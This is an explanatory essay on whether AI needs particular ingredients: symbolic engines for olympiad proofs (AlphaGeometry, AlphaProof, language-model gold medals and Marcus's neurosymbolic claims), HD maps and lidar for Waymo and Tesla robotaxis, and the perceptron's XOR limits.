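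By 2026, developers were also running large teams of agents, which are copies of a model that use tools and pass work to one another. Much of the time, the agents divide up the work. But when several agents try different approaches to the same part of a job and the team keeps whichever one works, the team is doing a search in which each branch is a whole attempt.

All of these methods need a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a program can count votes on them, and it can run tests on code. Two long proofs of the same theorem are almost never identical, so voting doesn't work, and something has to check each proof line by line.

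## Symbolic engines in mathematics

For decades, programmers have used symbolic modules, which manipulate explicit symbols by fixed rules, to check proofs line by line. Some researchers, most famously the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, think an AI also needs such a module to find proofs. They argue that a neural network that has only learned from examples will never reason reliably.

### Marcus's claim

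Since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus has argued for hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, which combine a neural network with symbol manipulation. He uses "symbol manipulation" to mean operations on variables. Given the rule *x* = *y* + 2, a program can compute *x* for any *y*. A network that learned the rule from examples may get *x* wrong when *y* is unlike anything in its training data.

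Marcus's wording has varied in strength. In *The Next Decade in AI* (February 2020), he wrote that for robust AI "we must have the machinery of symbol-manipulation in our toolkit". In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), he said only that hybrids seemed the best way forward, partly because networks struggled "even in domains as orderly as arithmetic". In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (July 2024), he wrote, "There can be no path to AGI without neurosymbolic AI." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) He thought the deepest problem was that language models "literally can't sanity-check their own work".

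None of these statements specifies a level of mathematics that a network can't reach. He came closer to a testable claim in a 2022 essay for the magazine Noema, *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, which distinguished systems with symbol manipulation built in, systems that can learn it, and systems that can't fully acquire it even with adequate training. He put the deep learning of the day, with some caveats, in the last group. His evidence included Minerva, a Google language model that still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. If he was right, more training would not get such a network to write long proofs reliably.

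Marcus was answering *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, by Browning and LeCun. They agreed that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but thought a network could learn to do it. They argued that a separate symbolic module might even hold the network back by forcing all its reasoning through a bottleneck.

### AlphaGeometry

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each, split over two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. Contestants must prove their answers, so a correct guess earns very little.

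In January 2024 a group at Google DeepMind presented AlphaGeometry, a system for the contest's geometry problems. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe how it combines a language model with a deduction engine, a symbolic program that stores facts about a diagram and applies a fixed set of geometric rules to them. The two parts take turns:

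1. The engine applies its rules until it has proved the theorem or can deduce nothing new.
2. If it has not proved the theorem, the language model proposes one extra point to add to the diagram.
3. The engine adds the facts about that point to its store and starts deducing again.

The group's simplest example is a proof that the angles at *B* and *C* are equal in a triangle *ABC* where *AB* and *AC* have the same length. The engine fails at first, so the language model adds a point *D*, the midpoint of *BC*. Now *BD* equals *DC*, and the triangles *ABD* and *ACD* share the side *AD*. All three pairs of sides match, so the engine can deduce that the angles at *B* and *C* are equal.

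Choosing which point to add is the hard part, because there are infinitely many options. Trinh and colleagues trained the language model to do this without human proofs. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, ran the engine on each, and traced its conclusions back to the facts they depended on. This gave them 100 million theorems with proofs. About 9% of the proofs used a point that the theorem didn't involve, and the model learned from these proofs which points are worth adding. The searchless chess networks had also learned from the output of a symbolic program, but AlphaGeometry kept its symbolic engine in the finished system.

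The group tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards. The table combines their results with those of a re-test that Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues reported three months later in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024).

| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing the whole proof | 0 |
| Wu's method, as first reported | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
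| The engine, with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| Wu's method, re-tested | 15 |
| The engine, with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| The engine plus Wu's method | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry plus Wu's method | 27 |

Gold medallists solve an average of 25.9 of these olympiad geometry problems. GPT-4 solved none, which in January 2024 was decent evidence that the language models of the time needed a symbolic engine for olympiad geometry.

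The evidence that the engine needed a language model was weaker than it looked. Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, involves no learning. It gives every point coordinates and turns every fact into an equation. For example, *AB* is perpendicular to *CD* if

(*x*_B − *x*_A)(*x*_D − *x*_C) + (*y*_B − *y*_A)(*y*_D − *y*_C) = 0

The method then eliminates variables one at a time to check whether the equation for the conclusion follows from the others. In theory this settles all 30 problems, but the equations can become too large for the computer's memory. Trinh and colleagues allowed up to 48 hours per problem and reported ten solutions. Sinha and colleagues translated the problems by hand for a geometry program called JGEX and solved fifteen, even though JGEX could not express four of the 30. The fifteen included two that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve, and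 fourteen of them took under five seconds each on a laptop.

In December 2025, *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* reported that a symbolic engine solved 25 of the 30 olympiad geometry problems when a program added points at random, and 28 when the program chose them by simple rules. So on this benchmark, the neural part of AlphaGeometry, the most famous hybrid of neural and symbolic methods, was optional.

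The benchmark also favoured AlphaGeometry because it contained only problems that the system's formal language could express. Of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, the original system solved 54% and its successor, AlphaGeometry 2, solved 84%, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025).

### AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

For the rest of mathematics, DeepMind used Lean, a language for writing statements and proofs that a program can check. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They start from *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*, and must name a number whose double is *m* + *n*. If they name *a* + *b*, Lean confirms that 2(*a* + *b*) = 2*a* + 2*b* and accepts the proof. It would reject *a* × *b*, however persuasive the argument looked in English.

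DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with a search through Lean proofs. It learned by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking which attempts had succeeded. This check was as dependable as the rules of chess, which determined who won AlphaZero's games. The Chinese laboratories that gave up on tree search in language models had no such check for ordinary text.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes how DeepMind tested its systems on the 2024 olympiad under rules it had fixed in advance. DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training before the problems came out, and experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. DeepMind used AlphaGeometry 2 for the remaining problem because Lean's library lacked basic geometric notions such as incircles. Two outside mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, graded the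 results.

The systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal standard. They took minutes on one problem and up to three days on others, while the students had nine hours for all six.

Marcus praised the result that week, with good reason, as a "powerful proof of concept" for hybrids. He also fairly objected that a system isn't really autonomous if human experts have to translate its problems. In the same essay, he wrote that generative AI had reached a plateau and that he expected the bubble to begin to burst within 12 months.

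### Gold medals without an engine

The next olympiad took place a year later. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42. Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced the same score for a Google DeepMind model in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Both models read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limits. Willison (2025) notes that neither used Lean or any other tool. Each solved the first five problems, including geometry, and failed on the sixth, for which only six of the 630 students got full marks.

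Olympiad coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs. OpenAI had not entered the competition (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025), and three former gold medallists reviewed its answers instead. Few people had expected a language model to win gold so soon. Even the mathematician Terence Tao had doubted in June that one could solve olympiad problems in real time (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*).

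This bypassed the symbolic module at gold-medal level. DeepMind had given its model a collection of good solutions and some tips on olympiad problems, but one of its researchers said that a version without either reached the same score. A stronger reason for doubt is that neither company has published its training data in full. DeepMind says that it trained on theorem-proving data, some of which may have come from formal systems. If so, a symbolic program helped to train the network, as Stockfish did for DeepMind's chess network. Either way, for olympiad problems the symbolic ingredient was relocated to the learned weights, since a valid proof has to follow the rules of inference and nothing else was there to apply them.

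*RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 olympiad, held in Shanghai. Huawei said that its system Celia also got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 students did. The companies received the problems after the students had finished, and RedNote said that the rules banned human help and that the organisers graded the answers. An investor, Deedy Das, also reported full marks for four other systems, but he ran that test himself.

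Neither news report says whether the 2026 systems used formal tools while they worked. The 2025 results are therefore better evidence of what a network can do by itself, although the 2026 scores were higher.

### Finding a proof and certifying it

An olympiad proof is short enough for a skilled grader to judge. Research mathematics is harder to check because the proofs are longer and nobody knows the answer in advance. Scientific American reported in 2026 that a basic language model asked to solve an open problem will often either say it is too hard or make up a nonsensical solution. To address this, research groups had other language models check each answer and send it back for more work. Nature reported that a system of this kind from the Swiss university ETH Zurich did best in a test on ten research problems, solving six.

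Marcus was therefore right that a language model's first answer needs checking, but these checkers were also language models, not symbolic modules. A checker trained on text similar to the prover's may miss the same errors. Lean does not have this weakness, because it accepts a proof only if each step follows.

AlphaProof used Lean to find proofs, by checking which attempts had succeeded, and to certify the final proofs. The 2025 models found their proofs without Lean, and human graders judged the results.

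OpenAI and DeepMind treated formal tools differently in 2025. The olympiad's organisers had emailed OpenAI about taking part in a Lean version of the contest. Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying the company declined because it was concentrating on reasoning in natural language. Luong and Lockhart wrote that DeepMind was still developing AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, and that they expected mathematicians to benefit most from agents that combine fluent language with formal verification.

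Lean certifies that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but people still have to check that this is the statement mathematicians had in mind. If the experts who translated the 2024 olympiad problems into Lean had left out a condition, AlphaProof could have produced a valid proof of a different statement.

The claim that mathematics needs a symbolic module is wrong for finding olympiad proofs, which neural networks can do without one. It holds for producing formal certificates, but almost by definition, because a formal certificate is a proof that a symbolic checker has accepted. People can also accept a proof without a certificate, as the olympiad's coordinators did when they gave five of DeepMind's 2025 solutions full marks.

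### Marcus's reply

Marcus thinks events have proved him right, because leading AI systems now use symbolic tools. He argued this in July 2025 in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, an essay about a language model from OpenAI and one from xAI. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) count a language model as neurosymbolic if it has a code interpreter to run the programs it writes. They also argue that a logical solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable".

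Marcus's boldest example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After its source code leaked, he pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a 3,167-line file made up largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. He called this "massive vindication" for himself and other supporters of hybrid AI.

This is partly right, since running a program multiplies large numbers more reliably than predicting the digits, and companies did give their models that ability. In his 2022 Nautilus essay, Marcus had also listed formal verification among the reasons to keep symbols, two years before AlphaProof's olympiad result. Some of his opponents seem to have judged this less well. In another Scientific American article, LeCun called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that adding a hand-made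 symbolic part was "probably a mistake". Yet Lean, which remains a separate program that doesn't learn, works well with networks.

Marcus now counts so much as hybrid that it is hard to see what could prove him wrong. Every neural network is surrounded by ordinary code, which at least feeds it text and prints the result. Belle and Marcus concede in a footnote that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Marcus also wrote in his Noema essay that a network that learned to manipulate symbols would be a hybrid. On these definitions, success with tools supports him, and even a network that succeeds without them can be called a hybrid because it has learned to manipulate symbols.

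It is fairer to judge him on the claims that ruled something out. If deep learning systems could not acquire reliable symbol manipulation, and language models could not check their own work, a language model without tools should not have been able to write five complete olympiad proofs in nine hours. Two such models did so a year after he said there was no path to AGI without hybrids. This doesn't refute his claim about AGI, which is a much higher bar than an olympiad, but it removes much of the support he drew from mathematics. The 2024 hybrid, which relied on engines and translators and took three days, scored seven points fewer, though on a different set of problems.

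His weaker claim, that hybrids are the best way forward, has held up much better. An engineer who believed it in 2022 would have kept working on formal tools, which would have been a good decision. But a forecaster who believed his stronger claim would have expected olympiad gold to require a better engine or an automatic translator into Lean.

Claude Code doesn't settle the matter. The leaked file shows that the product contains if-then rules, but not that the model's reasoning depends on them. Only an ablation of those rules could show whether it does.

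## High-definition maps in self-driving cars

In driving, unlike in olympiad mathematics, rival companies run services with and without the disputed ingredient, HD maps, on the same streets. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, uses the maps in its driverless taxis, while Tesla rejects them. In 2026 both companies were carrying passengers around Austin, Texas, with nobody in the driver's seat. The two services differ in many other ways, so comparing them gives only limited evidence about the value of the maps.

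### What the car does with the map

An ordinary navigation map records which streets connect and where a driver can turn. An HD map also records the edges of each lane, the stop lines, crossings, signs and speed limits, and the position of every traffic light. The mapping company HERE described its HD map in *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?* (2015) as billions of points that model the road surface to within 10 to 20 centimetres.

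To make an HD map, a developer's staff drive test cars through an area several times, record the sensor data and label it. *Mapping the way to safe and natural automated driving* (2021), a column by the analyst Sam Abuelsamid in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, put the usual time at four to six weeks for each new area.

The car first uses the finished map to work out where it is. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, and a lane is only about 3.5 metres wide, so the car measures its distance to mapped objects with lidar, a sensor that uses laser pulses. If the map places a sign 100.0 metres from the start of a street and the lidar detects it 31.2 metres ahead, the car is 68.8 metres along the street. A lamp post mapped at 75.0 metres and detected 6.4 metres ahead gives 68.6 metres. By combining many such measurements, the software can narrow the error to a few centimetres.

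The map also shows the software what to expect. In 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video of his car repeatedly trying to slow down because Autopilot had mistaken a low yellow moon for a traffic light. An analyst told Axios that an HD map would have prevented this, since it would show no traffic lights there. Developers can also add local advice to the map, such as stopping a little past the line at a junction with a poor view.

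The map also covers road that the sensors can't see, so the car can slow for a bend or a crossing hidden behind a lorry. But somebody has to keep the map up to date, and HERE admitted that the more detail it holds, the more often it will differ from the road.

### The consensus and Musk's dissent

In March 2021, Abuelsamid wrote that almost every developer of self-driving cars except Tesla made extensive use of HD maps. He thought companies relying on AI to guess from camera images in real time would probably fail. Mobileye, which supplies camera chips for driver assistance, had found a cheaper way to make the maps, using data sent by more than a million cars on the road. Together, these cars had mapped 700 million kilometres. Their data included where drivers actually stop and how fast they go, which a survey of the road surface would miss.

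HERE, which sells maps, had already conceded in 2015 that a car could technically drive itself without one. But Ian Riches, an analyst it interviewed, said that some form of map was "100 per cent necessary" for the most basic tasks. Another, Roger Lanctot, said there was no such thing as driving without a map, because a car needs rules such as not crossing a yellow line, and a rule book is in effect a map. By that definition, no car could ever count as driving without a map. Marcus's broad use of "neurosymbolic" has the same problem.

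At a Tesla event for investors in April 2019, Musk argued, roughly, that a car that needs an HD map will fail when the road changes, and that making the map is wasted effort for a car that doesn't need one. This leaves out cars that use the map as one of several sources of information and can still cope with a detour, which is how Waymo describes its own cars.

The two sides were also solving different problems. A taxi company can choose its cities and map them one at a time, while Tesla was selling cars to people who might drive them anywhere. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) similarly suggests that commercial fleets may be able to manage expensive sensors and maps, which are far less practical in consumer cars. Much of the disagreement about whether self-driving cars "need" HD maps probably came from people having different kinds of cars in mind.

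### Drawing the map on the move

A car without an HD map can find the lanes by online mapping, in which a neural network draws a lane map from the sensor data as the car drives. The network usually starts by converting the images from cameras around the car into a single grid seen from above, in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing a small patch of ground. It then turns the grid into a map. An early system, HDMapNet, labelled each cell with a category such as lane line or crossing. Later ones, such as VectorMapNet and MapTR, output each line directly as a series of points.

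Researchers usually train these networks on scenes from a few cities that already have HD maps, using the maps as the correct answers, much as the searchless chess networks learned from Stockfish. The network's weights therefore replace part of the HD map, but they hold a general ability to recognise lanes rather than a record of particular streets. The network still can't draw a crossing that is out of sight or a lane line under snow.

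Yin, Kan and Watzenig (2025), in *MAP*, argue that most end-to-end driving systems make little use of the lane maps they generate. They built a planner that takes the map features as a direct input and entered it in a competition. Compared with the standard system, it planned fewer paths that left the road (0.39% against 0.89%) and stayed closer to the real driver's path (an average of 2.56 metres away, against 3.07), but its collision rate was higher (0.96% against 0.71%). The new planner also made more use of the car's own speed and heading, so the improvements can't all be attributed to the map.

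"Mapless" is also a slightly misleading word, because it nearly always means only that the car has no HD map. The car still uses an ordinary navigation map to choose its route, so it has prior information about which streets connect but has to find the lanes itself. Nebot and Berrio Perez list maps and the desired route among the typical inputs of an end-to-end system, and an owner using Tesla's supervised self-driving software starts by entering a destination.

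Chinese carmakers were the largest group to switch. XPeng and Huawei at first offered driver assistance on city streets only where they had HD maps, which limited it to a few cities. In 2023 they and several rivals announced versions that didn't need the maps, and by the summer of 2024 Huawei, XPeng and Li Auto were offering them across most of China. They switched mainly because of the maps' cost and upkeep. Roads in Chinese cities change often, and each change makes the map wrong until a firm with a government licence surveys the road again.

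All of these systems had a human driver who was responsible for catching mistakes. Over the same period, Chinese operators of driverless taxis, such as Baidu, kept using HD maps. The maps had become optional for driver assistance, but that was weak evidence that driverless cars could do without them.

### Two taxi services in 2026

Waymo defends its HD maps in an August 2026 blog post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. It calls an HD map a "prior" and a kind of "mental memory" that helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and says the map frees the onboard computer to concentrate on whatever has changed. Waymo also says the maps speed up the checks it carries out before opening a service, which could make them useful even if the car drove just as well without them.

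Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, made a stronger claim in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, saying that better AI can't fully make up for missing HD maps. His claim is about reaching Waymo's standard of safety, not about whether a car can drive at all without the maps.

Tesla began offering self-driving taxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to supervise, and the first rides without one followed in January 2026. Tesla's AI chief said that by July its taxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised without a notable incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*).

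The table uses figures from Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, for miles driven with no employee in the car.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per week in Austin | 406,000 (average, April to June 2026) | 438,000 (week to 18 October 2026) |
| Miles per week in the whole US | 3.90 million (average, April to June 2026) | 558,000 (best week by late October 2026) |
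| HD maps | Yes | No, according to Tesla |
| Main sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |

When the Austin figures came out, Musk said it "was never a real contest". Lambert points out that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's average from the spring, because Waymo publishes its figures about three months after each quarter ends. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June.

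On 2 December Tesla announced that its taxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company didn't say how many were unsupervised. Many may not have been. A machine-written summary of Tesla's first taxi safety report, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), gives a total of 4.99 million kilometres, or 3.1 million miles, up to 18 October. If that was the driverless total, reaching 10 million by 2 December would have taken more than a million miles a week, nearly twice Tesla's best week up to then. That is possible, since the fleet was growing fast, but the 10 million figure is easier to explain if it includes supervised miles.

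It is also unclear how much Tesla learns about an area before its taxis arrive. *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers'* (Price, 2026) reports that Tesla's expansion plans include screening for dangerous railway crossings. A list of dangerous crossings contains much less information than an HD map, but it is still information about particular places gathered in advance. The network's weights may hold more, because Tesla trains on video from its customers' cars, many of which have presumably driven the same streets in Austin repeatedly. Tesla could find out how much this matters by testing its cars in a city left out of the training data.

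### Why the safety records don't settle it

Waymo calculates that its taxis had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. An independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

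Tesla's record is much shorter. According to the DoNews summary, the company's October report listed no injuries, whereas human drivers would have caused about nine injury crashes over the same distance.

How much does a zero prove? If a fleet should have *m* crashes on average, and crashes happen independently, the chance that it has none is

e^(−*m*)

For *m* = 9 this is about 1 in 8,000, so if the count is complete, Tesla's driverless cars are almost certainly safer than the human drivers in its comparison. Comparing them with Waymo's is much harder. Waymo's figures imply about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, or about two over Tesla's 3.1 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as Waymo's would have no injury crashes over that distance about one time in eight, so Tesla's zero is compatible with a fleet that is safer than Waymo's or somewhat more dangerous. Human drivers in the US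 have roughly one fatal crash per 80 million miles, so ten million miles can't show much about deaths.

The zero also depends on what Tesla counts. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) reports that Tesla updated its filing on a July 2025 taxi crash five months later, adding minor injuries and a hospital visit. The October report must either leave out the period when employees rode in the cars or count injuries differently.

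Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel, was in eight crashes in its first two months, as Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. The crashes were probably less serious than that sounds. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of them happened in driverless service at about 8 kilometres an hour or less, and that the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard.

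Crash rate comparisons can change a lot depending on which crashes are counted. EVXL estimated in February 2026 that Tesla's Austin taxis had crashed 14 times in 800,000 miles, or once every 57,000 miles, while people have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. But companies must also report minor bumps that most drivers would never report to the police. Electrek estimated that people crash about once every 200,000 miles when such crashes are included, which cuts the gap from about nine times to three and a half. That was still a poor result, because every taxi had an employee aboard to prevent crashes.

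Outsiders can't easily sort this out because Tesla redacts its crash descriptions in the federal database as confidential business information, while Waymo and several others provide detailed accounts. How much help Tesla's cars get is also uncertain. On some of the first Austin rides without an employee aboard, the employee followed in another Tesla, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin*. In the newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a persistent critic of Tesla, found five cases in the crash filings in which remote operators had intervened. He also argues that crashes were rising faster than miles driven.

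Even perfect records wouldn't show how much the maps contribute to any safety advantage Waymo's taxis have, because Waymo also has lidar, radar, a separate system that checks every planned path, and many more driverless miles to learn from. Nor do the companies divide into those that use hand-written rules and those that use learning. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that Waymo also trains its driving model end to end, although it keeps three large modules. Tesla and the British company Wayve favour one module and expect simplicity plus scale to win, as in Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson".

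### Testing the map by itself

A cleaner test is to change only the prior information that one driving system gets. Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026) did this at Oxford in *PriorEye*, although they were mainly interested in an alternative to the HD map. They collected Google Street View photos at 5-metre intervals along the roads in their test area. When an end-to-end planner chooses a path, their program looks up about 20 photos covering the next 100 metres of the route and gives the planner a numerical summary of each. These summaries give the planner information about how the road ahead looked on an earlier day, even if a bus is blocking the view now.

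They tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving scenes in which the planner proposes a path for the next few seconds and a simulator scores it. The score is a weighted average of measures including progress, comfort and lane keeping, multiplied by penalties for some faults, so a path that leaves the drivable road gets zero. In an appendix, they compared their photos with an HD map supplied either as a picture seen from above or as a set of lines. All the scores are for the same planner on a difficult set of scenes.

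| Prior information given to the planner | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 44.9 |
| HD map, as lines | 46.4 |
| HD map, as a picture | 47.1 |
| Street photos along the route | 48.6 |

The HD map helped, but ordinary photos helped more. This fits the view that HD maps are optional, and it suggests that much of their value comes from advance knowledge of the road, which other formats can supply. In one scene, where a pedestrian crossing lay ahead out of sight, the planner without photos averaged 24.2 kilometres an hour, while the planner with them slowed to 18.2.

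The advantage of photos over HD maps comes from one planner on one set of scenes, and another way of feeding in the map might have done better. The experiment also didn't test whether the map helps locate the car, since the system already had the car's position. The gain from photos varied a lot between planners, and another strong one, DrivoR, improved by only 0.7 points on the same scenes.

The photos made the planner slightly worse at avoiding collisions. Yeon and colleagues suggest that it drove more confidently because it had information about the road, even though old photos don't show the cars there today. The finished system still relied more on live sensor data than on the photos. Its score fell to 45.5 when the group removed the photos and to 22.0 when they removed the live sensor data.

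Old or misplaced information did less harm than one might expect. When the researchers deliberately gave the planner photos from 500 metres away, it still scored 45.3, slightly above the version with no photos. The planner could attend to a set of learned numbers instead when the photos didn't match the scene. This is some evidence against Musk's idea that a car that relies on prior information must fail when the information is wrong. Photos also helped when the cameras were dirty, raising the planner's score from 21.0 to 32.8 with simulated heavy mud on the lens.

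*PriorEye* still depends on a map, however. It assumes a graph of how lanes connect, and it needs the centre line of each lane to choose the photos. The group believes that a company could attach photos from its own fleet to the routing map it already has. That would be much cheaper than an HD map, but the company would still have to prepare information about each street before the car drives it.

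### Lidar

The dispute over lidar has followed much the same course. At the April 2019 event, Musk said that anyone relying on lidar was doomed, while Waymo says that cameras alone aren't enough for safe, fully autonomous driving at scale. Lidar measures distance directly, whereas a camera-based system has to infer it. Waymo's software matches the laser measurements to camera pixels to place each object precisely. Thirumalai told Axios that AI can't do much about something it can't see, and that Waymo's tests showed far better visibility with cameras, lidar and radar together than without any one of them. The driverless Teslas in Texas show that a taxi service can run without lidar, but not that such a service can match Waymo's safety record. Most of the Chinese cars that gave up HD maps in 2023 kept their lidar, which suggests that their makers were more concerned about the expense of surveying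 roads than the expense of the sensor. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that Waymo's hardware costs about ten times as much per vehicle as Tesla's, so lidar could be worth having for safety and still lose on price.

### Musk's dates

If HD maps had been the main obstacle to driverless cars, Tesla should have gained a large head start by rejecting them. Musk expected quick results.

| When Musk said it | What he expected | What happened |
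|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Full autonomy in about two years | In late 2017 Tesla was still selling driver assistance |
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla didn't make the trip by then |
| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020, and about 1,300 in December 2026 |
| January 2025 | Paid driverless rides in Austin in June 2025 | Rides began that month with an employee aboard, and the first without one came in January 2026 |

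Electrek called this "a full decade of broken promises". The 2019 prediction is the most useful for judging the argument about maps, because Musk made it at the same event where he dismissed HD maps. He was probably right that a driverless taxi could work without one. But the first driverless Tesla taxis arrived more than five years late, and the fleet is still far below a million.

One reason is that a developer that rejects an ingredient still has to build whatever replaces it. In 2019 Tesla's software included a lot of hand-written code. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the company's first true end-to-end system to 2024, when a single network replaced thousands of lines of rules. Tesla then needed about two more years before it took its employees out of the cars.

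Companies that kept HD maps were the first to launch driverless taxis. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, the year for which Musk had promised a million robotaxis. Until January 2026, the claim that driverless taxis needed HD maps was probably true of those that existed.

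## Cases where the missing ingredient was needed

In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proved one of the oldest claims about what neural networks require, so unlike the claim about HD maps, it will always hold. Many readers also treated the book as a forecast, and as a forecast it was badly misleading.

### XOR and the perceptron

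The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1957. The simplest perceptron is a single unit with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1. It has weights *a* and *b* and a threshold *t*, and it outputs 1 if *ax* + *by* is greater than *t*, and 0 otherwise.

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A unit that computes XOR would have to satisfy one condition for each pair of inputs.

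| *x* | *y* | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *a* > *t* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *b* > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Because *t* is at least 0, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* must be greater than *t*. But the last condition requires *a* + *b* to be no greater than *t*. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so more data or compute would not help find them.

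Minsky and Papert's theorems also cover larger machines. Rosenblatt's perceptrons could have a layer of fixed detectors between the image and the learned weights. Each detector looked at some of the pixels and output 0 or 1. Such a machine can compute XOR if it has a detector *d* that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, because *x* + *y* − 2*d* equals XOR. But that detector has to look at both inputs. XOR is the two-pixel case of the parity problem, which is to tell whether an image has an odd or even number of black pixels. To solve parity for an image of any size, at least one detector must look at every pixel. In a 20 by 20 image, that detector would look at all 400 pixels and could compute the answer by itself.

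### What readers took the theorems to cover

A network can compute XOR if it has a hidden layer, which is a layer of units between the inputs and the output whose weights are also learned. Two hidden units are enough. The first can output 1 if *x* + *y* is greater than 0.5, and the second can output 1 if *x* + *y* is greater than 1.5. The output unit subtracts the second from the first and outputs 1 if the result is greater than 0.5. When only one input is 1, the hidden units output 1 and 0, so the answer is 1. When both inputs are 1, both hidden units output 1, so the answer is 0.

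According to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of university lecture notes, Minsky and Papert knew that networks with several layers could overcome many of the limits of single-layer perceptrons, but they doubted that anyone could train them. That doubt was a hunch that their theorems did not support. Funding agencies concluded more simply that perceptrons don't work, and many people believed that no neural network could compute XOR.

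It is hard to say how much damage this did, since some research on neural networks continued through the 1970s. Papert told the popular story as a version of Snow White in his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, which is on the archive site Daily Papert. In his telling, symbolic AI was the jealous sister who wanted all of the Pentagon's research money, and he and Minsky were the huntsman she sent to kill her rival.

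The doubt about training was reasonable in 1969. Rosenblatt's learning rule adjusts a unit's weights when its answer is wrong, but nobody knows the right answer for a hidden unit. A program couldn't easily find it by trial and error either, because a small change to a weight usually doesn't change the output of a unit with a sharp threshold.

Backpropagation solves both problems. It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so every small change has some effect, and then works backwards from the network's error. Suppose raising one hidden weight by 0.01 would raise its unit's output by 0.002, which would raise the network's output by 0.006. If the network's output is too high, the program lowers that weight. Backpropagation calculates the effect of every weight in one backward sweep, which takes roughly as much work as running the network.

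Versions of backpropagation existed by the early 1970s. It spread after 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that it could train hidden layers, using XOR as one of their examples.

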